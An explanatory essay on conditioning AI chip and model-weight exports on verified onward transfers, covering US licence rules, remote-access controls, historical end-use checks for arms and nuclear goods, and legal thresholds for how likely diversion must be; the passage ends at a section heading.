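# Making AI chip sales and model-weight exports conditional on verified later transfers

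## Exports, later transfers and conditions on a licence

An export licence is a government's permission to send a specific item to a specific recipient abroad for a specific use. Most goods do not need one. Governments require licences mainly for items with military value, and since October 2022 the United States has required them for the most advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run AI models. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, raise a similar worry because anyone who has a copy can run the model.

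When chips or model weights are exported, the government is often less worried about the first buyer than about where the item goes next or who gets to use it. An *onward transfer* is anything that passes a chip, a copy of model weights or the use of either from the approved recipient to someone else. A *diversion* is an onward transfer to a person, place or use that the licence or the law does not allow. A government can try to prevent diversion by approving a sale on condition that certain things do or do not happen after export.

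### What a licence covers

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Part 750* of those rules sets out how licence applications are handled. Officials examine the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application, and agencies that disagree can take the dispute up through three committees and finally to the President. The process has a 90-day limit, but the count can pause while officials check who the recipient is and whether the application is truthful, or while the State Department asks the recipient's government for an assurance about the end use. If the end user or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account.

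How hard it is to get a licence depends on the policy for the item and destination. Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. Under *case-by-case review*, it judges each application on its facts.

The licence covers only the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described, and it generally runs for four years. The licence holder must tell the other parties in writing which conditions bind them. A false or misleading statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice.

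### An invented sale

Suppose a US chip designer sells chips to a server maker in Singapore. The server maker builds them into servers and supplies them to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents computing power to a company in China.

US jurisdiction attaches to the item. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, an item of US origin remains subject to the EAR however many times its holders re-export, transfer or sell it. A server built in Singapore with the chips may also be subject to the EAR, because the rules cover foreign-made products that contain more than a specified percentage of controlled US content. Chips made in Taiwan may be covered too, because the rules extend to certain foreign products made with US technology or software.

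Two legal definitions matter most here. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a *re-export* as shipping or transmitting an item from one foreign country to another. If the item only passes through a country on its way elsewhere, the re-export is to the final destination, so servers that stop in Malaysia on their way to China count as going to China. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an *in-country transfer* as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without being moved.

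| Step in the sale | Name in US law | Who sees it at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Designer ships chips to Singapore | Export | Designer, server maker, carrier, customs on both sides |
| Server maker ships servers to Malaysia | Re-export | Server maker, data centre, carrier, customs in Singapore and Malaysia |
| Data centre passes servers to another Malaysian firm, or changes their use (a possible extra step) | In-country transfer | The data centre and any new holder |
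| Data centre rents computing to the company in China | No shipment; since November 2026, possibly a change of end use that needs a licence | The data centre, and any reseller between it and the customer |

The US government can directly observe only the first step. To trace the second, it depends on the server maker's records or on help from two foreign governments. The last step leaves no customs record, and even the data centre may not know whom it is serving. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) distinguishes the customer who signs the contract from whoever ultimately benefits from the computing, and an intermediary can stand between the two. Host governments may learn somewhat more. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard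 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), but neither figure would identify a customer.

Both shipments in this sale now need a licence. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an account of the November 2026 rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists Singapore and Malaysia among the destinations the rule added, with an exception for certain US-related parties.

Some further terms recur in this field:

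- **Knowledge**: in the EAR, awareness of a high probability that something exists or will happen, as well as certainty.
- **Red flag**: a warning sign in a transaction that the exporter must resolve before shipping.
- **"Is informed" letter**: a notice by which BIS tells a company that a named item, recipient or use now needs a licence.
- **End-use certificate**: the recipient's signed promise about who will use an item, for what, and that nobody will pass it on without consent.
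- **Post-shipment check**: an inspection, after delivery, of whether an item is where and with whom the licence says.
- **Location verification**: a technical or physical means of testing whether a chip is where its exporter says it is.
- **Remote access**: using chips or a model over a network without receiving the chips or the weights.
- **Total processing performance (TPP)**: the BIS measure of a chip's computing power, which multiplies operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation.
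- **Restricted-country company**: a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR), which includes China.

### Conditions that forbid and conditions that require

Most conditions on later transfers are prohibitions, and the basic US prohibition is so general that BIS no longer prints it on every licence. Before December 2014 a licence might carry the line "No resale or transfer without prior authorization from the U.S. Government." According to BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014), the agency dropped the line because a licence authorises only the transaction in the application, so a resale that the applicant never asked for is already unauthorised. Officials still write a specific condition when they refuse an applicant's request to re-export, and they are more likely to add conditions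 when an application is vague about what will happen. Breaching a condition violates the EAR and can bring administrative or criminal penalties.

In the invented sale, a licence that lists the server maker and the Malaysian data centre by name and location lets the servers be shipped between them, subject to any further conditions. It does not let the data centre sell the servers to a neighbour.

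A condition can also require something to happen. The server maker might have to prove within 60 days that the servers reached the named data centre, or the buyer might have to make a promised investment in the United States in return for the chips. The ordinary licensing rules include a similar but more limited requirement for temporary exports. A company licensed to send goods abroad temporarily must apply for authorisation to dispose of them if it decides not to bring them back.

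If a licence forbids resale, a lack of reports to BIS could mean either that there was no resale or that nobody noticed one. If the licence instead requires proof of delivery, a recipient that sends none has failed the condition, and BIS can act without finding a single chip. The requirement puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the records, which is a considerable advantage when the government has few inspectors. However, a delivery receipt can be forged, and a genuine one for 1 March doesn't show what happened to the chips on 2 March. A promised investment is easier to observe, but it doesn't show who is using the chips.

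### Before shipment, after shipment, and the next shipment

Conditions also apply at different stages, and a January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China and Macau has conditions at each one. The rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the applicant certifies a list of facts and commitments.

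The exporter must meet some of these conditions while the chips are still in the United States. An independent US laboratory must confirm the performance of every shipment, though it may test a sample. The applicant must also describe the recipient's physical security and customer screening procedures, and list any intended remote users from China and seven other places. BIS can examine all of this while it can still block the export, the strongest sanction available to it.

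Other undertakings concern conduct after delivery. Military end users and other barred parties must not get remote access to the chips. If the recipient rents out computing, it must not pass model weights trained on the chips to an end user whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS authorises it. The applicant is vouching, through the recipient if necessary, for the recipient's future conduct, which nobody can test the way the laboratory can test a chip's memory bandwidth.

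The rule also makes shipments depend on earlier ones. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may be at most half the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers, for use in the United States, between its launch and the date of application. A designer that has sold 200,000 units for US use can therefore export up to 100,000 identical ones. BIS can check this from the seller's records without inspecting anything abroad. But because the cap depends on the seller's US sales, it would stay the same even if a buyer in China diverted every chip.

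The November 2026 rule ties a recipient's future supply to its own conduct. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to restricted-country companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue doing so, or "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns chips the data centre does not yet have, so its force depends on how much the operator wants them.

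Revocation works in much the same way. BIS can order a shipment back while it is in transit, and BIS (2008) clarified that a party that receives an "is informed" notice during transit must stop until it has a licence to complete the transaction. Once the servers are running in Malaysia, BIS can impose penalties and refuse further sales, but it no longer controls the goods.

The January relaxation applies only to exports from the United States. If the Malaysian data centre wanted to send the same model of chip on to China, its application would face a presumption of denial under that rule. A plausible reason is that the laboratory test and the rest of the certification take place when a chip leaves the United States, and a chip in Malaysia has already left.

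### Chips, weights and remote access

A chip can be in only one place at a time. Part 750 requires licences for physical goods to state a quantity and a value, so officials can compare the number of chips on the licence with the number in the building. If someone has smuggled 500 chips from Malaysia to China, an inspector can discover that 500 are missing, though the inspector may be shown substitutes or arrive too late.

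When an employee copies model weights, the original stays on the approved server, so an inspector will not find anything missing. Counting does not help either, which may be why the EAR exempts software and technology from the quantity limit. A licence to release technology to a company normally also covers its permanent and regular foreign employees at the approved site, so many people can lawfully have access. BIS can order the return of hardware, but ordering the return of a file cannot establish that no other copy exists. A condition on weights must therefore have most of its effect before the first release. US law currently has no separate classification for weights. A January 2025 rule created one, but BIS declined to enforce it, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

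Remote access involves no shipment, and for years BIS treated this as decisive. BSA (2023), a software industry group, quotes a 2009 BIS opinion that renting out computing falls outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." BIS (2014) restated that view in a letter about cloud software. The November 2026 rule covers some of these cases by treating a change in what the chips are used for, above a threshold of computing power, as a transfer that needs a licence.

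Remote access is in one respect easier to control than a smuggled chip, because the operator can cut it off in seconds. But only the operator can do so, and the evidence of who logged in is in the operator's own records. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports the critics' point that a chip in Singapore might serve a US university or a Chinese military contractor, and that its location reveals little about which. Even a perfect count of the servers in Malaysia would not cover the last step of the invented sale.

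Remote access to chips can also lead to a transfer of model weights. The Chinese company might rent the Malaysian computing for three months, train a model and download the weights. Ending its access in the fourth month would stop further training, but the company would keep the model. This is presumably why the January 2026 rule restricts the weights trained on exported chips as well as access to the chips.

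### Deciding before the event

The central difficulty is timing. BIS has about 90 days to decide on a sale, but the onward transfer that concerns it may come years later, by a company that took no part in the application. The rule that a false statement voids a licence does not solve this, because the application may have been truthful. The Malaysian data centre may have had no Chinese customers when the designer applied, and sign its first one two years later. When officials decide on the licence, they can only judge how probable such a transfer is. The EAR's "knowledge" test is one attempt to define when a probability is high enough to count. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) summarises the test as including awareness of a high probability.

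Waiting may not settle whether a diversion has occurred, because it may happen without anyone in government seeing it. CSIS judges that BIS lacks the scale, tools and reach to monitor chips across complex global supply chains. Weak monitoring misses diversions and also makes a clean record less informative. Let *p* be the chance of a diversion and *d* the chance that officials detect one if it occurs, and assume no false alarms. If officials detect nothing, the chance that a diversion has taken place is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). For illustration, if *p* is 20% and *d* is 30%, a clean record lowers the estimate only to about 15%. If *d* is 90%, the estimate falls to roughly 2%. A government that rewards a clean record with further shipments will therefore often give a diverter the same reward as an honest buyer when detection rates are low.

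## End-use certificates, delivery checks and consent to retransfer before AI chips

Governments tried to control later transfers of machine tools, reactor fuel, missiles and rifles long before they controlled AI chips. Over about 75 years they introduced certificates, consent requirements, inspections and, most recently, a compulsory clause in sales contracts. Each of these can show something narrow, for example that goods crossed a border or that a missile was in storage on the day of a visit, but none can show that no diversion has occurred.

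### Import certificates and delivery verification

On 1 January 1950 the United States and six Western European countries began to coordinate their controls on strategic exports to the Communist world. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) had 15 members by 1953. One member's refusal to license a sale to the Soviet Union achieved little if a company could ship the goods to another member and send them on from there. A glossary by the National Academies describes the procedure that the United States, other CoCom countries, Austria and Hong Kong sometimes used to prevent this. It relied on an *import certificate* before the sale and a *delivery verification* after it.

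The procedure outlived CoCom and is still in US regulations. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748* sets out the steps for a US importer. Suppose a German company wants to sell a controlled machine tool to a firm in Ohio:

1. The German government makes the export licence conditional on a US import certificate.
2. The Ohio firm signs a form promising to bring the machine into the United States or, failing that, not to send it anywhere else without US approval. The Commerce Department validates the form. The firm passes it to the seller, and the German government must receive it within six months.
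3. The machine arrives. If the German government also wants a delivery verification, US customs certifies that the machine has entered the country, and the Ohio firm sends the certified form back to the seller.

The importer does most of the paperwork. If it resells the machine to another US firm before delivery, it must get that firm's written acceptance of the same obligations, and the importer remains responsible for delivery. But it can keep its customer's name from the German seller. BIS examines the delivery papers and issues a notice confirming only that the goods arrived. A data centre that doesn't want to name its customers to a chip designer could in principle use a similar arrangement, with a government as the intermediary.

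The US can penalize both the American and the foreign party for a breach. If an importer fails to return the delivery verification, the seller may also face penalties at home, so the exporting government can punish someone even if the importer is outside its jurisdiction.

The importer's promise ends on delivery. After that, US export law governs the machine, and the German government depends on American officials to stop a re-export. Relying on them is reasonable between countries with similar controls, but it passes the problem to another government without solving it. A Malaysian delivery verification for the servers in the invented sale would have the same limit.

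CoCom could do little when a partner's controls were weak. Membership was voluntary and the committee could not enforce its rules, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. Congress had threatened to cut off aid to countries that exported restricted goods, but no administration ever did. Some covert exports certainly got through. American businesspeople often cited a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland, although much of their evidence against allied companies was anecdotal. Nobody knew how much was exported covertly, so it is hard to judge how well the certificates worked.

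### Consent to retransfer

As well as relying on its partners, the United States applied its own re-export rules to goods after they had been sold abroad, as it does with chips today. A French firm that had bought a licensed American product needed a new US licence to re-export it. Much of the burden fell on allies. West German officials complained to the Office of Technology Assessment that decisions were slow and unpredictable, and French officials suspected that Washington was delaying their exports to help American competitors.

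Under section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the United States may sell arms to a foreign government only if that government agrees not to transfer them, or use them for another purpose, without the President's prior consent. To request consent, the holder tells the State Department which weapons it wants to transfer and to whom. The President may agree only if the United States would itself transfer the weapons to that recipient. A new holder of significant weapons must normally also promise not to pass them on without consent.

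A country that commits a substantial violation can lose its eligibility for further US arms. The President must also report to Congress on receiving information that such a violation *may* have occurred. The State Department investigates possible violations, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO concluded that the department should improve both its investigations and its reporting. It also found that Defense Department staff abroad were using "professional judgment" to decide which incidents to pass on to the State Department, according to The Intercept (2025). A legal duty to report possible violations is much less useful if the people who first hear of them don't know what counts as one.

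A government that consents to a retransfer also may not learn whether the weapons arrived. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many countries asked to pass US-made weapons to Ukraine. The State Department approved the requests in 12 days on average, according to Defense One (2024), much faster than for other destinations. GAO found that neither the State Department nor the Defense Department verified that the approved weapons arrived. State did not consistently ask donors to report delivery. Defense officials often learned of a transfer only when the weapons reached Ukraine, if they learned of it at all, and they acknowledged that their records were inaccurate. These donors were friendly governments that had asked permission, which is the easiest case for a consent rule.

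Retransfer rules are stricter for nuclear exports. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with the partner country before the United States exports reactors or their fuel. Since 1978, new agreements have had to include the partner's promise not to transfer these items without US consent. The promise also covers plutonium that the partner produces in a supplied reactor or from supplied fuel. The nearest equivalent for chips is the January 2026 condition on model weights trained on exported hardware, although weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied.

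The partner needs separate US approval to reprocess or enrich supplied material. Plant operators must keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check those accounts against what they can measure on site. Operators and the IAEA's member states therefore share the cost. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or abandons its IAEA safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the return of what it supplied. The United States would still depend on the partner to hand the material over, but it would know roughly how much to ask for.

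### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

In the 1990s Congress added section 40A to the Arms Export Control Act. It requires monitoring that gives "reasonable assurance" that recipients are complying with US requirements, as quoted in the National Law Review. Two programmes divide this monitoring according to how the weapons are sold.

**Blue Lantern**, run by the State Department, covers sales by private companies. Officials can check a transaction before they grant the licence, between licence and shipment, or after delivery. They try to confirm that the foreign buyer and end user are genuine and that the sale matches the application. The government bears most of the cost, although the exporter and buyer may have to wait and answer questions.

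In fiscal year 2022 the department began 305 checks in more than 60 countries, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter. It closed 226, of which 67, or 30%, were unfavourable. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that more than 40% of the cases closed in fiscal 2019 turned up inconsistencies or information that officials could not verify. The firm put the unfavourable share at over a third for fiscal 2024 and just under a third for 2025.

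Checks of buyers regularly find problems that the paperwork did not reveal, but these figures do not measure how often goods are diverted. An unfavourable result can mean that a foreign company did not reply, or that its answers did not match the licence application. Many of the checks also take place before shipment, when there is nothing to divert. If officials pick the transactions that look risky, as is likely with only a few hundred checks a year, the share of unfavourable results is also a poor guide to ordinary sales. When a check finds a problem before shipment, the State Department can refuse the licence, but after shipment its main options are to penalise the parties and block their future purchases.

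**Golden Sentry**, run by the Defense Department, covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. The most sensitive items, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles, receive "enhanced" monitoring. Staff record each item by serial number, and in Ukraine the rules called for a first inventory within 90 days of arrival. US personnel do much of the monitoring, and the recipient has to store the items securely and make them available for these checks.

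The war in Ukraine severely tested American monitoring of exported weapons. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that by 2 June 2023 inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion worth of weapons under enhanced monitoring, or 59%. The Defense Department could not confirm that these weapons were still there, though that doesn't mean they were missing. GAO found that American staff could not observe some of the weapons directly and let Ukrainian officials report on them instead, and that the department had not formally assessed how well this worked. Ukraine had strong reasons to cooperate and to keep its missiles, so self-reporting was probably less risky there than it would be with a data centre that profits from an undisclosed customer.

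The Intercept reports that later reviews found marked improvement as the United States added staff and expanded its monitoring. This is some of the better evidence that such checks improve with more money and effort. The State Department also suspended routine Blue Lantern checks in Ukraine in 2022, relied on the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify transactions, and resumed limited site visits in fiscal 2023.

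The Commerce Department, which controls AI chip exports, has also had trouble with end-use checks. After it took over licensing most commercial firearms exports from the State Department, GAO recommended that Commerce address personnel gaps and potentially conflicting duties in its monitoring.

### On-site checks by Switzerland and Germany

Most European governments long relied on the buyer's written declaration. Greenpeace (2019), which campaigns against arms exports, cited criminal trials of employees of the German gunmakers Sig Sauer and Heckler & Koch as evidence that such declarations are highly vulnerable to deception. The German government had already reached a similar practical conclusion and introduced inspections in 2015.

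Switzerland started earlier. Since November 2012 it has been able to reserve the right, when licensing a sale, to visit the buyer and check that the weapons are still there. SECO's *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025), a report by the Swiss economic affairs secretariat, records 65 such checks in 40 countries since then, or about five a year. In 2024 SECO approved 1,914 export applications, for goods including 61,232 small arms and light weapons, and carried out checks in six countries.

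Even rare inspections can find problems. In February 2025 Jordan did not let Swiss inspectors see certain weapons, and the inspectors found "no trace" of some others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. SECO already treats the risk of retransfer as a reason to refuse exports, so a failed inspection can affect future sales, though it cannot recover the missing weapons.

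Germany requires some foreign buyers to agree to a possible inspection before it licenses an arms sale. The policy covers small arms, light weapons and certain other firearms sold to state buyers outside the EU, NATO and a few countries that Germany treats like NATO members. The buyer also promises not to re-export the weapons, or pass them to another user in its own country, without German consent. It must generally destroy the old weapons that the new ones replace, and the destruction leaves evidence.

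German export officials and the local embassy then arrange the visit. Inspectors usually only need to look at the weapons, and they check a sample if there are many. If the buyer has broken its promise or refuses the inspection, Germany in principle stops supplying that country with weapons of war and closely related equipment until the matter is resolved. Because the consequence is the same in both cases, a buyer that has broken its promise has much less reason to refuse an inspection.

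Germany makes few inspection visits. A Bundestag paper records one in 2018, to South Korea, with no objections. In 2025 Germany made checks in Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil, according to the government's annual report on arms exports, the Bundesregierung's *Rüstungsexportbericht 2025* (2026). The report refers to "a large number" of checks since 2017 without giving a total, and explains that Germany's restrictive policy on small arms leaves few exports to inspect. Kriener (2025) objects that inspectors test only whether the weapons are where the buyer said they would be, and that nobody systematically records how buyers use them. Location checks on rented chips also don't show how the chips are used.

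Swiss inspections may become rarer. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of Swiss voters approved a law easing arms exports, The Straits Times reported in *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules*. Under the text in Swissvotes' *Kriegsmaterialgesetz* (2026), the government *may* demand a promise not to re-export when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it, and will generally waive the promise for components in international supply chains. Without the promise, Switzerland would also lose the right to inspect. Supporters argued that the change would keep the Swiss arms industry competitive. Retransfer conditions evidently lose exporters sales as well as creating administrative work, because buyers can go elsewhere.

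### Few, large and countable

The record suggests that counting helps most when each item can be individually identified, its number is on a list, and inspectors can reach it. Reactors are the clearest case because they are few, very large and hard to move. Missiles are smaller, but serial numbers allowed auditors in Ukraine to quantify what the Defense Department had failed to check. For much the same reason, the Swiss could establish that individual weapons were missing in Jordan. Import certificates and consent rules depended less on the size of the item than on the cooperation of the receiving government.

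AI chips are small and numerous, which seems to count against them. But the number of items that matters is also different. Suppose the Malaysian data centre should have 10,000 chips and has secretly sent 500 to China. An inspector who chooses 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − (1 − 500/10,000)^60 ≈ 0.95

If only five chips are gone, the chance that the sample detects the loss is about 3%. A full inventory is worthwhile for anti-aircraft missiles because even five missing would be alarming, but five missing chips would add very little to anyone's ability to train a large model. A modest sample of chips could therefore detect the losses that matter most at a single site, at a fraction of the cost of a full count.

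This assumes that the inspector chooses the serial numbers, gives the operator no time to borrow substitutes, and can tell a genuine chip from a relabelled one. It also assumes access, which Jordan did not fully grant. Stealing five chips from each of 100 sites would be much harder to detect than stealing 500 from a single building.

### The EU clause against re-export to Russia

The European Union took a different approach after 2022, when companies in third countries were supplying Russia with goods that EU firms could no longer sell there. Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014 requires EU exporters of certain goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers outside listed partner countries. The law firm Fieldfisher lists the goods as aviation items and jet fuel, firearms, and "common high priority items", which include many electronic components. Contracts concluded from 19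 December 2023 needed the clause by 20 March 2024. Older contracts needed it by 20 December 2024 if they ran past that date.

The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024) says that many exporters already used such clauses voluntarily, and that making them compulsory would add legal certainty and deter buyers from re-exporting to Russia. In the Commission's model clause, quoted by the National Law Review, the buyer promises not to sell or re-export the goods to Russia, directly or indirectly, and to use its "best efforts" to keep later buyers from defeating the ban. According to the consultancy Baker Tilly, the Commission expects the exporter to have the right to end the contract and claim a noticeable penalty if the buyer breaches the clause. The regulation also requires the exporter to tell its national authority once it learns of the breach.

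The clause alone is not a way to verify compliance. Nearly all the burden falls on the exporter, which has to negotiate the terms, investigate its customers and take action against any that break the contract. The exporter may not want to discover that a good customer is doing so. A reseller two steps down the chain hasn't signed the exporter's contract, so it is bound by the terms only if each earlier buyer has passed them on.

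Still, the approach is useful for goods that sell in the millions, too many for any government to inspect one by one. A European authority may have no power over a trading company in Central Asia, but the exporter can stop the next delivery and claim the penalty. The exporter first needs evidence of the resale, however, and a trading company that intends to supply Russia has every reason to sign the clause and withhold that evidence.

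## How likely a later transfer must be before the law acts

An exporter's evidence that its buyer will resell to a barred customer usually falls short of proof. The buyer may be vague about its own customers, the delivery address may belong to a freight forwarder, or there may be news that other companies' chips have gone missing in the same city. Lawmakers have to decide how much evidence of this kind is enough for the law to restrict the sale.

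How likely a later transfer must be depends partly on the legal consequence at issue. Even within one legal system, the thresholds differ for requiring a licence, refusing one, and finding that somebody has committed a crime.

### The knowledge test in US export law

Many licence requirements in the EAR depend on what the exporter knows. The nuclear rule in an older edition of *Title 15*, the part of the US regulations that covers commerce, is typical. It requires a licence if "at the time of the export or reexport you know" that the item will serve certain nuclear activities, directly or indirectly. An item that normally needs no licence can therefore need one because of what the seller knows about the buyer.

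*Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), a BIS proposal to change the definition of knowledge, quotes the existing definition in full. Knowledge includes certainty that a circumstance exists or is "substantially certain to occur", and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or from "willful avoidance of facts". The definition doesn't give a percentage for "high probability".

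Lawyers call this kind of avoidance wilful blindness. According to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, the same "high probability" wording has been in the main US law against foreign bribery since 1988 and in the EAR since 1996. Prosecutors use this wording in bribery cases against companies that pay through third-party agents. A chip designer that sells through a distributor without asking about the distributor's customers is in much the same position as a company that pays an agent abroad without asking where the money goes.

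The test depends on what the exporter was actually aware of, so it covers an exporter that chose not to ask but may not cover one that was merely careless. BIS's 2004 proposal would have covered careless exporters too, by using the standard of what a reasonable person in the exporter's position would conclude. It would also have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". BIS argued that this wording change would make no difference in practice, because companies already treated anything more likely than not as highly probable.

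That was probably true of cautious companies. But the reasonable-person test looks like a real change, because it would have covered a seller that failed to draw an obvious conclusion. Neither amendment became law, and the definition still refers to a high probability. It is therefore open to argument whether a 55% chance of diversion counts as a high probability, although BIS evidently thought in 2004 that it did.

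The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows when it ships, but a separate prohibition in the EAR can apply to what it learns later. That prohibition stops companies from servicing, financing or otherwise dealing in an item when they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. If a chip designer learns in June that a customer diverted its January shipment, it can't then repair those chips, even if it did nothing wrong when it shipped them.

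### Red flags and "is informed" letters

BIS publishes its list of red flags as guidance in Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR. The list dates from the mid-1980s. It had 12 entries in 2004, when BIS proposed expanding it to 23. The January 2025 rule on AI chips and model weights added red flag 28.

A red flag counts as evidence under the knowledge test but isn't itself a violation. In 2004 the guidance still included a statement that it did "not change or interpret the EAR". If an exporter notices a warning sign and ships without asking about it, BIS can use that as evidence of conscious disregard. The exporter has a defence if it asks, gets a credible explanation and keeps a record of it. BIS's 2004 draft would have expected more inquiry from a manufacturer filling a special order in an industry it knows well than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods.

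Most red flags concern something odd about the buyer or the order, but red flag 28 concerned a type of work. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), it applied to cloud companies that help train very large models for customers from outside a list of favoured countries. BIS considered that this work in itself created "a substantial risk" of an unlicensed export of the weights, because weights are digital. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and then apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to apply. The rule that replaced this one in November 2026 bases the red flag on the buyer's behaviour again. According to the National Law Review (2026), a data centre raises a red flag if it cannot or will not provide sufficient information about its customers, and the exporter must resolve this before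 going ahead.

Under the same November 2026 rule, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that specified items present an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, a restricted data centre. The company then needs a licence, whatever it believes about its customer. This is useful when officials have intelligence they can't share. "Unacceptable" has no fixed probability either, and BIS could reasonably find a 5% risk unacceptable for 50,000 chips but tolerable for 50.

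### Needing a licence, refusing one and committing a crime

Both routes lead first to a licence application. An exporter that thinks diversion is highly probable can apply instead of abandoning the sale, if it is willing to give BIS the facts. In 2003, BIS identified 149 applicants that needed a licence only because they had knowledge of a particular end use or end user.

BIS can refuse a licence application without finding that diversion is probable. It reviews licences for restricted data centres case by case. For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the National Law Review lists three considerations: US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. For example, BIS could refuse a licence where it puts the risk of diversion at 5% and grant another at 20% because the second buyer has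 agreed to inspections.

Criminal liability requires much more. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person commits a crime by wilfully violating the controls, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. BIS's 2004 proposal would expressly have excluded the EAR's description of criminal liability from its new definition of knowledge. Administrative penalties do not require wilfulness, so BIS can fine a company that shipped without a required licence by mistake.

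The standard of proof is easy to confuse with how likely the exporter thought diversion was. Prosecutors must prove the defendant's conduct and state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. A jury can be sure that an exporter thought diversion highly likely, even if the exporter was not sure it would happen.

### Treaty, EU and UK standards

The table lists the main standards roughly in order of how much evidence they require, from least to most. *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (2025), an English High Court judgment about fighter jet parts, quotes Articles 6 and 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty and the UK's first two licensing criteria.

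| Standard | Operative words | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU dual-use Regulation 2021/821, Articles 4 and 10 | Items "are or may be intended" for a use of concern | Exporter needs a licence once the authority has informed it |
| US "is informed" power | "Unacceptable risk" of restricted use or diversion | Exporter needs a licence |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 11; EU and UK Criterion 7 | "Risk" of diversion | Government must assess the risk and may refuse |
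| EU and UK Criterion 2 on the laws of war | "Clear risk" that the items "might be used" | Government must refuse |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | "Overriding risk" | Government must refuse |
| EAR knowledge test | "Awareness of a high probability" | Exporter needs a licence |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6(3) | "Knowledge" that the arms "would be used" | Government must refuse |
| US criminal law | "Willfully" | Prosecution |

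The order is only approximate, partly because governments disagree about what some of the words mean. Article 6(3) forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In the High Court, the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq argued that constructive knowledge was enough, meaning that the state ought to have known of a risk. The British government replied that the article requires actual knowledge. The court described the disagreement without resolving it.

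Article 7 applies when Article 6 does not. The exporting state must assess whether the arms could contribute to serious violations, consider measures that would reduce the risk, and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. Al-Haq read this as forbidding any transfer that would more likely than not contribute to such violations. The government read it as letting the state weigh the risk against the export's contribution to peace and security. The state could then approve an export despite probable misuse if the benefits were large enough, but would have to refuse one even when misuse was unlikely if the benefits were too small to outweigh the risk.

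Article 11 requires the exporting state to assess the risk of diversion and to consider ways of reducing it, such as extra documents, joint programmes with the importer or refusal of the export. The EU's and the UK's criteria for arms exports both cover diversion in their seventh item, which directs officials to consider matters such as the recipient's record on re-export. Neither set of criteria gives a probability at which refusal becomes automatic.

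Criterion 2 does require refusal when there is a "clear risk" that items "might be used" for internal repression. The word "might" means the misuse need not be likely. "Clear" seems to describe the evidence for the risk, so a well-documented 10% chance could meet the test while a speculative 40% chance did not, although officials could also take "clear" to mean substantial. The UK version also covers diversion, because officials assessing this risk include items they have "reason to believe" someone will divert to internal repression.

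The EU's dual-use Regulation covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Under Article 4, a national authority can require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported arms. That possibility is enough for the authority to act, but the exporter must notify the authority only if it is aware of such an intention. The authority then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one when the exporter has grounds for suspicion. Article 10 lets a member state require a licence for items on another member's national control list, again after informing the exporter, when public security or human rights are at stake.

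### One hundred shipments with a 5% risk

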